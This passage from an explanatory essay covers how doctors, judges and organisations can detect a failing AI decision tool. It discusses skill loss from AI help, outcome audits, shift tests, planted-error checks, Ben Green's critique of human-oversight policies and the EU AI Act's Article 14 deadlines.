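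Laboratory experiments outside medicine have found short-term effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports one in which people answered reading comprehension questions with or without AI help, and then everyone worked alone. Those who had lost their AI solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more of them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the AI was removed, though weaker solvers may have asked for more help. Effects over a single session could come from disappointment or broken concentration as much as from lost skill.

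If doctors' skill does fade, they also become less able to notice a failing algorithm. When a doctor's own accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, the multiplier in the earlier formula falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the same decline in the AI's accuracy has a third less effect on how often the doctor and the AI agree.

### What an organisation can see

A court or hospital has the records of everyone who uses a tool and can look for changes that no single user could detect. Suppose the share of defendants under 25 rises from 20% to 26%. A judge with 50 cases would see, on average, 13 young defendants instead of 10, and would not find that unusual. Across 1,000 cases, the court would see about 260 instead of 200, and that increase of 60 is nearly five times the standard error of about 13.

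A useful test has to single out the shifts that could make the model wrong. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a test called the Detectron, which trains additional models to agree with the original on familiar data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The additional models have little room to disagree when the new cases resemble the old ones, but if they can disagree easily, the original's answers on the new cases depend on arbitrary features of how it learned. The test doesn't need outcomes, but the paper points out that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that can be identified without them. A statistical test of the inputs would therefore miss the effect of text reminders on missed court dates, just as a judge would.

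Outcome audits can find that kind of change because they compare predicted risk with what happened in recent cases. If a tool gives 500 released defendants an average risk of 20%, about 100 should miss court. If only 70 do, the tool is overestimating risk, because chance would rarely produce a gap that wide.

Outcomes are also far more informative than agreement. If the risk tool's accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, a court would need about 170 cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. A judge who is right 60% of the time and relies only on how often they agree with the tool would need about 4,900 cases, and would have to remember them all accurately. But audits are slow when outcomes take a long time to appear, and they omit the defendants whom judges jailed.

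An organisation can also test its people by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to luggage scans. In a hospital, the system would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it. The test also needs many planted errors to give a precise estimate. If doctors catch six of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Even a high rate would show only that they catch the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant, and only while the test makes errors more common than usual.

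Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, and should share responsibility for doing so. Doctors' suspicions can still help. Participants in the experiment had a 12.5% chance of noticing a decline. If 20 doctors each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would notice is $1 - 0.875^{20}$, or 93%. A hospital that collected doctors' suspicions and checked them against its records could learn of a failure that most of its doctors had missed. It would need to know how often doctors raise false alarms, which the experiment could not measure.

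### Rules that require human oversight

Many laws nevertheless make individuals responsible for noticing when an algorithm is unreliable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what they ask, such as reliably catching an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a doubtful algorithm and leaves front-line staff to take the blame when it fails. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight they propose will work, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

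The heart-sound experiment supports the objection about ability. The Pittsburgh study is a partial exception because the call workers protected families from many wrong scores, though they seem not to have discovered the fault. Green's demand for evidence applies whichever side of this dispute is right. An agency that believes its staff can catch errors could test this by planting some and publishing the results.

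Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the most prominent rule of this kind. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine and criminal justice. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies and malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and override or stop it.

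People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it, and Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch or how soon they should notice a decline. A hospital could give its doctors a stop button and a training course on automation bias and still get the results that Schlicker and colleagues found. Other articles partly fill this gap. They require developers to keep collecting data on how their systems perform after sale, and they require organisations using the systems to monitor their operation and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

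Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and the courts, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation planning its oversight would need to check which date is in force for its kind of system.
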